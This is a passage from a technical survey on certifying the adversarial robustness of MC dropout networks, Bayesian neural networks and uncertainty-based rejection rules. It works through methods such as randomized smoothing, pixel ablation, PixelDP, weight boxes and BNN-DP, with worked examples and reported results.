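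The calculation also doesn't cover the inputs between the centres. Each input in a box is within ε/3 of the centre, so if the average has a Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most Lε/3 inside the box. But the same constant limits the change from the original input to Lε anywhere in the ball, without any boxes. Using the boxes therefore only allows L to be three times larger.

A Lipschitz constant can certify a dropout network without boxes. If every subnetwork has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so does their exact average, and enough passes at x then give a certificate with a small failure probability. Keeping L small is difficult. A mask that doubles the remaining units can double the bound at each dropout layer, so ten such layers can multiply it by 1,024. Networks trained without a Lipschitz limit usually have a bound that is far too large even before dropout increases it.

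### Why input noise gives a guarantee and dropout noise does not

Randomized smoothing also takes all its samples at one input x, yet it certifies a whole ball around x, because the distributions of noisy copies of x and of a nearby x' overlap heavily. The network's output on a noisy copy doesn't depend on which input the copy came from, so the vote at x bounds the vote at x'.

In MC dropout, every subnetwork receives exactly x. The masks have the same distribution at every input, but this does not give a certificate, because each subnetwork may respond differently to x and x', and forward passes at x measure only the responses to x.

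The same overlap calculation applies to the layers after a dropout layer. Suppose the dropout rate is one half and an attacker's change alters the values of r hidden units, all active both before and after the change. The later layers receive the same values in both cases only if the mask switches off all r units, which happens with probability 2^(−r). If r is 1, half the masks let the change through, so a class with 100% of the votes could fall to 50% and lose its majority. An attack on an image normally alters many hidden units, which leaves almost no overlap.

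Random noise does not necessarily make a classifier more robust, even if it is added to the input. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues analysed a problem with a single input number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best classifier uses the sign of the input. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, and retraining moves the decision boundary by 1 to compensate. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attack budget is 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

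| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| One noisy pass | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over very many noisy passes | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Noise improves only the last column, because the noisy classifier has fewer correct predictions to lose. A majority vote restores the accuracy, but it also restores the original classifier and all its adversarial examples. Smoothing would certify this classifier correctly, although the noise would not have made it more robust.

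Fresh randomness does little to stop attackers either. Earlier attacks on five published random defences had averaged the gradient over 10 to 1,000 random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues used one draw per step, adjusted the step size and the number of steps, and still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time.

### Switching off pixels instead of hidden units

Dropout-like masks can give a certificate if they act on the input. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image and replace the others with a symbol that means "no information". A network classifies many such copies, and the most common class is the prediction. The attacker may change up to ρ pixels in any way.

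The masks do not depend on the image, just as in MC dropout. But most of them remove every pixel that the attacker has changed, and the network then receives exactly the same copy from x and x'. For an image with d pixels, the probability that a mask keeps at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only these masks can change their votes, so no class can gain or lose more than Δ. A class whose share of the vote exceeds 0.5 + Δ must keep its majority.

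An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the method keeps 45 of them and the attacker changes eight, Δ is 0.38, so a class needs more than 88% of the votes. If it keeps 100 pixels, Δ rises to 0.67, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. With fewer pixels, the method is more likely to miss the attacker's changes, but the image is harder to recognise. The table shows one of Levine and Feizi's best compromises for each data set.

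| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with ablation | Median number of pixels certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

Each certificate uses 10,000 masked copies and has a failure probability of at most 5%, much higher than the 0.1% Cohen and colleagues allowed. The ImageNet figures come from 400 images. On MNIST, the best attack tried needed to change a median of 31 pixels, so the certified eight may be well below the number actually needed to fool the model.

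Marking which pixels are missing matters a great deal. A competing method by Lee and co-workers replaced pixels with random values, so the network could not distinguish them from genuine ones. Its median certificate was four pixels on MNIST and a single colour value of one pixel on ImageNet.

Ablation protects only against attacks on a small number of pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel slightly, and then every mask keeps some changed pixels and Δ is 1.

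### Noise behind a layer of bounded sensitivity

Noise inside a network can also give a certificate if the layers before the noise cannot amplify the attacker's change too much. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which places a noise layer after layers with a known sensitivity S, which is a Lipschitz constant for those layers.

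The simplest version uses Laplace noise, whose density falls by a factor of e for every distance b from its centre. An attacker with budget ε can shift the values that enter the noise layer by at most Sε in the ℓ1 norm. This changes the probability density of any set of noisy values by at most a factor of e^κ, where κ = Sε/b. The later layers receive only the noisy values, so the average of each class score, which lies between 0 and 1, also changes by at most this factor. The correct class's average can fall by a factor of e^κ while a rival's rises by the same factor. The prediction is therefore robust if

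average score of the correct class > e^(2κ) · highest average score of any other class

With averages of 0.8 and 0.1, the ratio is 8 and κ can be as large as ln(8)/2, or about 1.04. If b = 0.5, the certified ℓ1 radius is then 0.52 for S = 1 and 0.26 for S = 2.

PixelDP estimates the average scores by sampling at x and uses Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound to allow for the sampling gap. The factor e^(2κ) accounts for the neighbour gap. MC dropout can allow for the sampling gap in a similar way, but it has no equivalent of the factor that accounts for the neighbour gap.

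The guarantee holds only if no connection bypasses the noise layer and training keeps S fixed. A bypass would give later layers information without noise. If S were not fixed, the network could learn to enlarge the values before the noise layer until the noise hardly mattered. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend placing the noise early in the network, because sensitivity bounds soon become loose in deeper layers.

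For ImageNet, PixelDP put a small network in front of an existing classifier. This network was trained to reproduce its input, with noise added after its first layer. PixelDP certified 60% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 9.2 points on CIFAR-10.

The layers after the noise layer can also be random, so a designer could use MC dropout in them. The certificate would then cover the average over both the noise and the dropout masks, but the guarantee would come entirely from the noise layer.

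### Why bounding every mask is too pessimistic

A verifier can also try to bound the exact average of an ordinary dropout network, without adding any noise. The easiest way is to find the lowest margin over all inputs in the ball and all masks. This is sound because an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. But it lets the attacker choose the mask as well as the input, when masks are actually drawn at random.

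With s = 1, the two-ReLU example becomes

m(x) = 1.5 − z₁ReLU(x) − z₂ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The lowest margin for any mask is −0.5, for instance at x = 1 when z₁ = 2. The lowest expected margin is 0.5, because at x = 1 half the masks give −0.5 and the other half give 1.5. MC dropout averages probabilities instead of margins, but the conclusion is the same. At x = 1, the correct class has a probability of 0.38 or 0.82, which average to 0.60. The average is at least that high everywhere else in the interval.

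The worst mask becomes less likely as the number of units grows. If the example had 100 units instead of two, each contributing a hundredth of z|x|, the lowest margin would still be −0.5 and the lowest expected margin 0.5. But only one mask in 2^100, or about 10^30, would produce the lowest margin.

### Bounding the average directly

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, developed a method that bounds the exact average without assuming the worst mask. In the two-class example, the wrong class has the probability q(m) = 1/(1 + e^m), which depends on the random margin m. For any function λ,

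average of q(m) = average of [q(m) − λ(m)] + average of λ(m)

The first average on the right is at most the largest value of q(m) − λ(m) over all possible margins. If λ is linear, the second depends only on the average margin, which is much easier to bound.

In the example, m lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and q(m) falls from 0.62 to 0.18 over this range. The straight line between these endpoints has a slope of −0.22, so a good choice is λ(m) = −0.22m. The largest value of q(m) + 0.22m is 0.512. The average margin is at least 0.5, so the average of λ(m) is at most −0.11. The wrong class therefore has an average probability of at most 0.402 throughout the interval, which certifies the prediction. This bound is exact here. Using the worst mask alone would give a bound of 0.62, which is too high to certify the prediction.

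For a deep network, Berrada and colleagues use one such function for each layer and improve the functions by gradient descent. Any choice of functions gives a valid bound as long as the final calculation does not underestimate the maximum. They prove that the best functions give the exact answer, but finding them is as hard as the original problem, so their dropout experiments use linear ones. The last step also takes time proportional to 3^d for d classes, which is manageable for ten classes (59,049 cases) but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

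Their dropout experiments certified that a network stays unsure about unfamiliar images when an attacker tries to make it confident, not that its label stays the same. Networks trained on MNIST had to recognise images from EMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters, as unfamiliar, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to do the same with CIFAR-100. The AUC here is the probability that a familiar image receives higher confidence than an altered unfamiliar one.

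| Dropout network | ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed AUC, bounds over every mask | Guaranteed AUC, bounds on the average | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| VGG-64, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

Bounding the average gives a guarantee even when bounding every mask does not. But guessing has an AUC of 50%, so none of these results guarantees that the detector is better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 is also tiny, about a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The guaranteed AUC is far below the AUC under attack, so it remains unclear how robust the networks are.

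A non-exhaustive search of the literature from 2022 to 2026 found no newer method that directly certifies the exact average of a dropout network.

### From the exact average to a deployed system

A certificate for the exact average does not fully cover a system that draws fresh masks, because each prediction uses a sample average that can differ from the exact one. A pointwise bound on this sampling error is enough, since the attacker has to submit x' before the system draws the masks. For example, suppose a two-class network is certified to give the correct class an exact average probability of at least 0.636 throughout the ball. By Hoeffding's inequality, a prediction from 100 passes then has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong at any given input in the ball.

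However, an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly. In the two-ReLU example at x = 1, the exact average is correct, but an average over ten passes is wrong 5.5% of the time, so an attacker who tries 50 times has a 94% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Averaging over 100 passes reduces the error rate to about two in a million. If the same masks were used for every prediction, repeated attempts would no longer help, but the attacker could then search for an input that the network misclassifies with those masks. The resulting ensemble would also need its own certificate.

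## Can a Bayesian neural network be certified?

MC dropout averages over a very large but finite number of subnetworks. The weights of a Bayesian neural network usually follow Gaussian distributions, so infinitely many weight settings contribute to each prediction. A certificate therefore has to cover every input the attacker may choose and account for the whole posterior.

### Two kinds of robustness

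Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole perturbation set T:

P_safe = P(f_w(x') is safe for every x' in T), where w is a random draw from the posterior

"Safe" usually means that the network predicts the correct class, but the condition can be stricter. Decision robustness holds if the averaged prediction gives the correct class the highest probability at every x' in T.

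Neither property implies the other. In the earlier ensemble example, two networks have margins of 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, for x between −1 and 1. If the posterior gives each a probability of one half, P_safe is 0, because each network is wrong somewhere. But the averaged prediction is correct everywhere. At x = 1, the networks' probabilities for the correct class are 0.82 and 0.38, which average to 0.60.

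Conversely, suppose that there are two classes and that networks making up 99% of the posterior give the correct class a probability of 0.501 throughout T, while the other 1% give it zero. P_safe is then 99%, but the average probability is 0.496 and the averaged prediction is wrong. A stricter definition of "safe" prevents this. If a safe network must give the correct class a probability of at least 0.9, a P_safe of 56% guarantees an average above one half.

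Decision robustness is the relevant property for a system that averages its predictions, as Bayesian neural networks normally do. P_safe suits a system that draws one network and keeps using it, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows which network the system drew.

### Estimating probabilistic robustness by sampling

Each weight setting drawn from the posterior gives an ordinary network, which a standard verifier can check on the whole perturbation set. Cardelli and colleagues use this to estimate probabilistic robustness. They repeatedly draw a network and verify whether it is safe, stopping when their estimate of the share of safe networks is accurate enough.

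Cardelli and colleagues set both the largest acceptable error θ and the failure probability γ to 0.075, so an estimate of 90% means that P_safe is at least 82.5%, with 92.5% confidence. With these values, the sample-size formula given earlier for dropout passes requires 292 networks. If P_safe is close to 0 or 1, a tighter bound lets the procedure stop sooner. For example, it needs at most 181 networks when the confidence interval lies above 0.9.

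The number of networks that must be sampled does not depend on how many weights each one has. This is a major advantage over the methods described below, but the approach has a small probability of error and requires verifying each sampled network separately.

Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, variational inference and MC dropout as ways of obtaining the posterior for a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes ones from sevens. Their verifier was too slow for whole images, so they let the attacker change only a few selected pixels. With HMC and variational inference, the estimated robustness fell gradually as the attacker's budget grew. With MC dropout, it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, so nearly all the sampled networks failed at about the same budget. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the model's uncertainty, which fits Smith and Gal's observation that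 dropout covers only weights close to one good setting.

The experiments on all ten MNIST digits and on a two-class set of traffic signs used known attacks instead of the verifier. The results therefore estimate how many of the sampled networks resist those attacks, but do not prove robustness. HMC was more robust than the other methods under strong attacks on MNIST, but its network classified only about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly. The traffic-sign network had about 4.3 million parameters, far more than the verifier could have handled.

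### Boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues look for bounds on both properties that hold with certainty. Their method divides the problem into boxes of weights, where a box specifies an interval for every weight in the network:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and let each weight vary by a fixed number of standard deviations around it.
2. Propagate the intervals for the weights and the inputs through the network together.
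3. Compute the posterior mass of the box, which is the probability that a random weight setting falls inside it.
4. Repeat for more boxes and combine the results.

In step 2, the verifier multiplies one range by another. The smallest and largest products always come from the ends of the two ranges. If a weight lies between 1 and 2 and the value it multiplies lies between −1 and 3, the four products of the endpoints are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the result lies between −2 and 6. Linear relaxation can also handle these products.

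For probabilistic robustness, the method counts a box as safe if its whole output range is safe. The total mass of the safe boxes, counting overlaps once, is a lower bound on P_safe. To get an upper bound, the method attacks the network at the centre of each box and checks whether every network in the box is wrong on the altered input. It then subtracts the total mass of these unsafe boxes from 1.

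For decision robustness, the method finds the lowest probability that any network in a box gives the correct class at any input in T. It multiplies this by the mass of the box and adds up the results:

average probability of the correct class ≥ Σ_i (mass of box i) · (lowest probability in box i)

The formula sets the correct class's probability to zero for all weights outside the boxes. For example, if the boxes hold 90% of the posterior mass and the lowest probability of the correct class in each box is 0.8, the bound is 0.72. A certificate needs boxes that hold more than half of the mass, because the remaining networks might all favour the same wrong class.

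### Why posterior mass is the main obstacle

A model with one weight shows the trade-off in choosing the width of a box. Suppose the margin is w · x, where x is between 0.5 and 1.5 and w is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. One box centred on the mean gives the following bounds.

| Interval for w | Posterior mass | Lowest margin | Bound on the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
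| ±1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| ±2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| ±3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| ±4 standard deviations | 99.99% | 0 | Just under 0.50 |

The true minimum of the average probability is 0.73. The narrowest box fails to certify the prediction because it leaves out too much probability mass, and the widest fails because it includes a network whose margin is zero.

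A box of the same width holds much less probability mass when the network has more weights, because every weight has to lie inside its own interval. If the weights are independent, the mass of the box is the product of each weight's probability of lying in its interval.

| Number of weights | Mass within ±3 standard deviations | Width needed to hold half of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.73% | ±0.67 standard deviations |
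| 1,000 | 6.7% | ±3.39 |
| 10,000 | About 2 in a trillion | ±3.98 |
| 471,000 | About 10^−553 | ±4.8 |

The last column shows that slightly wider intervals are enough to recover the mass, but the output bounds are already very loose at these widths. Suppose a hidden unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by an independent weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of only 3.2, because most of the random variation cancels. Intervals of ±3.39 standard deviations let the sum vary by ±339, since they include the case in which all 1,000 weights are at their upper limits at once. The next layer then multiplies this range by another set of intervals.

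Splitting one large box into many small ones would tighten the bounds, but halving each of the 1,000 intervals would produce 2^1,000 boxes. In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) conclude that dividing the weight space works only for small networks or posteriors with little variance.

### Results reported for weight boxes

Wicker and colleagues nevertheless report useful bounds for much larger networks. The table summarises their results for Gaussian posteriors.

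| Task | Network | Boxes | Reported result | Time per bound or image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 5,000 parameters | 5, ±2.5 standard deviations | P_safe above 98% for 74% of 1.8 million input regions | 0.5 seconds |
| Strength of concrete | 100 hidden units | 10, ±2 | P_safe above 70% up to a typical radius of 0.03 | 1.7 seconds |
| MNIST | 128 hidden units | 5, ±2.5 | Correct class above 0.5 on average up to a radius of 0.075 | 25 seconds |
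| Traffic signs, two classes | 471,000 parameters | 3, ±3 | 53.8% of 250 images certified at 2/255 | 34 seconds |

They also report that P_safe is below 5% in about 21% of the collision system's regions. They computed the bounds in parallel and analysed all 1.8 million regions in 61 hours.

The traffic-sign network is convolutional and takes colour images with 2,352 values. For one speed-limit sign, Wicker and colleagues report that the probability of the correct class is at least 0.81 throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. For a nonsense sign, they report an upper bound below 0.75 on the probability of each class, so they describe the network as certifiably uncertain about it. With a stricter limit of 0.55, they report certified uncertainty for eight of ten nonsense signs, nine of ten foreign signs and 398 of 400 images of random noise.

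However, the network classified only 72% of the test images correctly, even though there were just two classes. An ordinarily trained version reached 98%, but the method could not certify that version's robustness or uncertainty on any image tested.

These results do not appear to follow from the published formulas. With 471,000 independent Gaussian weights, three boxes of ±3 standard deviations can hold at most about 10^−552 of the posterior mass. The lower bound on every class's probability should then be practically 0 and the upper bound practically 1, which certifies neither a correct prediction nor uncertainty. The collision network has the same problem, since its five boxes should hold less than 10^−26 of the mass. Wicker and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so their figures for Gaussian posteriors are better treated as unverified claims.

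The HMC results do not have this problem. HMC produces a finite list of weight settings, so each box can have zero width and the boxes together still contain all the probability mass. The certificate therefore applies to a finite ensemble. On the collision networks, each bound took 0.07 seconds to compute, and the lower bounds on decision robustness were higher on average than with variational inference.

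### Growing the boxes step by step

A fixed width is a poor choice if some inputs tolerate much larger changes in the weights than others. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, start with a small box around each sampled weight setting and enlarge it in steps. They stop when the verifier can no longer prove the box safe, and keep the last box that passed.

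A second version of the algorithm uses the gradient of the margin to enlarge the box further in directions that seem harmless. In the one-weight example, raising w only increases the margin, so the interval needs a lower limit but no upper one. If 1,000 independent weights each had one harmless direction, removing the limit in that direction would raise the mass of a ±3 box from 6.7% to 26%. In real networks, a change that helps at one input may hurt at another, but the verifier still checks every enlarged box.

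Batten and colleagues prove that their lower bounds on P_safe are tighter than those from boxes of fixed size, and report improvements of up to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, their method still needs boxes that are wide enough to hold substantial probability mass and narrow enough to verify.

### Averaging one layer at a time

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, bounds decision robustness without using weight boxes. It averages over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and assumes that weights in different layers are independent. Let V_K(z) be the average output when the last layer receives the values z. For each earlier layer,

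V_{k−1}(z) = the average of V_k(ReLU(s)), where s contains the layer's random weighted sums of z

At the input, V_0(x) equals the averaged prediction of the whole network. This approach is dynamic programming, the "DP" in the name.

Averaging layer by layer helps because a weighted sum of fixed values is Gaussian when the weights are Gaussian. In the example with 1,000 weights, BNN-DP can use one Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.2, whereas weight boxes produce a range of ±339. The case where every weight is extreme in the same direction counts only in proportion to its tiny probability.

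There is also an exact formula for the average after a ReLU. If the sum has mean μ and standard deviation s, then

average of ReLU = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the cumulative probability used for smoothing. With μ = 1 and s = 1, the average is 1.08. An interval of ±3 standard deviations would establish only that the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 4.

The functions V_k are too complicated to compute exactly for a deep network. BNN-DP bounds them above and below with piecewise linear functions, where each piece applies to one region of a hidden layer's possible values. One region extends to infinity, so the bounds cover the whole posterior. Almost all the experiments needed only two regions per hidden layer. Finer divisions give tighter bounds, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of units.

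Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with Berrada and colleagues' earlier method for bounding averages. That method requires weights with a limited range, so they cut off the Gaussian distributions at three or five standard deviations. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cutoff of three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior's probability mass. The earlier method therefore solves an easier problem, and its bounds do not hold for the full network.

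BNN-DP still gave much tighter bounds on a regression task that predicts the motion of a robot arm. With two hidden layers of 256 units and an input radius of 0.001, it limited the average output to a range 0.97 wide, while the baseline, with a cut-off at three standard deviations, gave a range 2,716 wide. But with three such layers, BNN-DP's range was 69 wide even at half that radius, so its bounds also become loose as networks get deeper.

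The classification results show how small the certified ℓ∞ radii are. The table gives averages over 100 test images.

| Data set | Network | BNN-DP | Baseline, cut off at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer of 64 units | 0.0150 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST | Three hidden layers of 64 units | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| FashionMNIST | One hidden layer of 64 units | 0.0128 | 0.0080 |
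| CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00021 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first radius is about four brightness steps, and the CIFAR-10 radius is less than a thirtieth of one step. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the baseline certifies a larger radius, but only for the truncated posterior, and it took more than 100 times as long as BNN-DP.

### Training for certifiable Bayesian robustness

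Training can also shift the posterior towards weights that are easier to certify. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, do this by changing the likelihood, the quantity that measures how well a weight setting fits the training data. Normally, the likelihood of one training example is the probability that the network gives its correct label. Their robust likelihood is

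λ · (probability at the original input) + (1 − λ) · (lowest probability in the perturbation set)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Interval propagation supplies a lower bound on the second probability. The likelihood concerns one weight setting at a time, so the calculation doesn't need boxes of weights.

For example, suppose that two weight settings both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every training image, but under attack that probability can fall to 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Their ordinary likelihoods are the same. With λ = 0.5, their robust likelihoods are 0.85 and 0.55 per image. Bayesian inference multiplies the likelihoods of all the images, so if both settings were equally probable before training, the first is about 78 times as probable as the second after ten images.

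This method certified up to 75% of test images on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. Wicker and colleagues report that training with the robust likelihood doubled the largest certified radius compared with ordinary training. However, single networks trained with the methods described earlier can be certified on a larger share of images at larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

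The 2021 certificates apply to the average of a finite number of networks drawn from the posterior, not to the exact average over all possible weights.

### The certificate depends on the approximate posterior

Wicker and colleagues state in the 2023 paper that their bounds apply to the approximate posterior the user obtained by HMC or variational inference, not to the true posterior. A certificate for one approximation doesn't carry over to another, even if both come from the same training data.

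A worse approximation can be easier to certify. If the standard deviations of all the weights were divided by 100, a box of weights containing the same probability mass would be 100 times narrower, and the output bounds would be much tighter. But the network would then behave almost like an ordinary one, with little uncertainty about its weights. A robustness certificate therefore does not show that the uncertainty estimates are good.

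Lechner and co-workers looked for sets of weights that they could prove safe, then modified the posterior to give zero probability to all weights outside them. Every network drawn from the new posterior is therefore safe. Batten and colleagues note that this approach, which relies on mixed-integer programming, works only for small networks.

A deployed system averages only a limited number of networks sampled from the approximate posterior, so even a certificate for the exact average leaves the sampling gap described for dropout.

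## Can an uncertainty score itself be given a guaranteed bound?

Most of the certificates described so far concern the predicted class. A defence that rejects uncertain inputs also needs a guarantee that its uncertainty score exceeds the threshold τ at every altered input the model misclassifies. Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for simple scores, mainly the confidence (the highest class probability). Other work guarantees properties of many predictions together, such as how often a set of labels contains the correct one.

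### Why a score is harder to bound than a label

To certify a label, a verifier only has to prove that the margin stays positive, so a loose bound is often enough when the margin is large. A bound on an uncertainty score has to be tight enough to compare with the threshold τ, which cannot be very low because unaltered inputs have to pass.

Mutual information is especially difficult to bound, because it is the difference between two entropies that tend to rise and fall together. Suppose class 2 is correct and an ensemble has two members. In some part of the perturbation set, each member gives class 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The ensemble is wrong there, so the defence must reject every input in that part. The table shows what these ranges imply, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

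| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Mutual information, from separate entropy bounds | 0 | 0.348 |
| Mutual information, exact | 0 | 0.063 |

Bounding the two entropies separately gives an upper bound of 0.348 nats, the highest predictive entropy minus the lowest average entropy. Reaching it would require the average prediction to be 0.6 while both members predict 0.9, which is impossible. The true maximum is 0.063 nats, when one member predicts 0.6 and the other 0.9.

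However, the defence needs the lower bound, which is 0 in both calculations. The ranges allow both members to predict 0.75 and so agree exactly. The verifier therefore cannot certify any positive threshold on mutual information. It could certify a threshold of 0.3 nats on predictive entropy, which is at least 0.325 nats throughout.

To do better, the verifier has to bound the disagreement directly. If it could prove that one member's probability always exceeds the other's by at least 0.2, the mutual information would be at least 0.024 nats. Analysing the members together could in principle prove this, but the gap may not always be that large, because ordinary training does not stop the members from making the same mistake.

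### Bounds on a smoothed network's confidence

Randomized smoothing counts votes, so a noisy copy of the input that the network classifies with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet correlated very little with the network's confidence. They therefore average the class probabilities over the noisy copies and bound the average.

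The smoothing theorem gives a simple version of this bound. If a class has average probability p at x, its average at any input within ℓ2 distance R of x lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). This range allows for the worst possible network, which gives the class a probability of 1 on some noisy copies and 0 on the others.

The individual probabilities can rule that network out. Suppose that half the copies give the class a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, for an average of 0.75. For an attack of size σ/2, the simple formula guarantees an average of only 0.57. But every copy gives at least 0.6, and the attack can reduce the share that give 0.9 only from 50% to 31%. The average is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.31 = 0.69. In general, for levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n,

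average at x' ≥ Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − R/σ), with s₀ = 0

where P_j is the share of noisy copies of x whose probability is at least s_j. Kumar and colleagues estimate these shares from 100,000 copies. One statistical inequality covers all levels at once, with an error of about 0.006 and a failure probability of 0.1%. As with ordinary smoothing, the resulting bound holds on the whole ball.

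A defence that rejects low-confidence inputs needs an upper bound on the probability of each wrong class. The theory provides one, though the experiments reported only lower bounds. Suppose a two-class system answers only when the average confidence is at least 0.8, and the correct class has 0.95 at x. The wrong class must rise from 0.05 to 0.8, which requires an attack of size at least 2.49σ. Without rejection it must reach only 0.5, which requires 1.64σ, so rejection increases the certified radius by about half. In this two-class setup, rejection can at most double the radius, because the unaltered input must itself reach 0.8. This agrees with Tramèr's general limit on what abstention can achieve.

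The bound limits how far an attacker can move the confidence, but the confidence may have been unjustified before any attack. Kumar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that confidence matches the probability of being correct.

### Letting noisy copies vote "uncertain"

Smoothing can also certify a rejection rule without bounding the score. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) labels each noisy copy of the input with a class, or with "uncertain" if the network's uncertainty about that copy exceeds a threshold. The system returns the most common label, and rejects the input if that label is "uncertain".

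Let p_A, p_B and p_U be the vote shares of the winning class, the next class and "uncertain". Däubener and colleagues give two ℓ2 radii:

R_CC = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(the larger of p_B and p_U)]

R_NCL = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Within R_CC, the system keeps answering A, so an attacker can't force an error or a rejection. Within R_NCL, the system is supposed to either answer A or reject the input. With vote shares of 70%, 10% and 20% and σ = 0.5, R_CC is 0.34 and R_NCL is 0.64.

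Rejection can make it harder to change the answer. If all the "uncertain" copies would otherwise have voted for B, the vote under ordinary smoothing would be 70% to 30%, and the certified radius would be 0.26, which is less than R_CC. If they would have split evenly, the ordinary radius would be 0.42. An ideal score is therefore high on the wrong side of a decision boundary and low on the right side.

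But the published proof of R_NCL has a gap. It shows that A and "uncertain" together keep more votes than B, but the system counts them separately, so B can still win. Suppose the input is a single number and the network predicts A below 0.26, "uncertain" from 0.26 to 0.64, and B above 0.64. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, this network gives the vote shares above and an R_NCL of 0.64. At x' = 0.5, B has 39% of the votes, A has 32% and "uncertain" has 29%, so the system returns B.

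The guarantee would hold under a stricter rule, where the system answers only when a class has more than half of all votes. B could not win within R_NCL, because A and "uncertain" together still have more votes than B. However, the system would also reject some unaltered inputs that it now answers.

The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.4, with entropy as the score and a failure probability of 0.1% per input. Däubener and colleagues chose thresholds that reduced clean accuracy by at most 1% on separate validation images.

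| Data set and system | Using R_CC | Ordinary smoothing | Using R_NCL, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on noisy images | 47.9% | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 58.9% | 60.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser and a classifier trained to be unsure near adversarial examples | 42.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet, denoiser and vision transformer | 49.4% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

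The differences are small. The largest reported increase in the average radius was 20.9%, for the third system using a different score, the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the same test, R_CC was 11.8% smaller than the ordinary radius.

This approach works for any uncertainty score, because the smoothing theorem treats the network and its rejection rule as one base classifier, which may be random. Each noisy copy of the input could go through 20 dropout passes and count as "uncertain" if the mutual information across those passes is too high. That would certify a rejection rule based on mutual information without needing a lower bound on the mutual information itself. With 100,000 noisy copies, it would take two million passes. Däubener and colleagues mention MC dropout as a possible source of the score but tested only scores computed from a single pass.

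### Guaranteed low confidence on unfamiliar images

An attacker may also start from an image that belongs to none of the classes and try to make the network confident about it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks whose confidence provably stays low throughout an ℓ∞ ball around many such images. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation to find an upper bound on how far each class's score can exceed every other class's. If no class can lead another by more than 0.5 in a ten-class network, for instance, the confidence is at most

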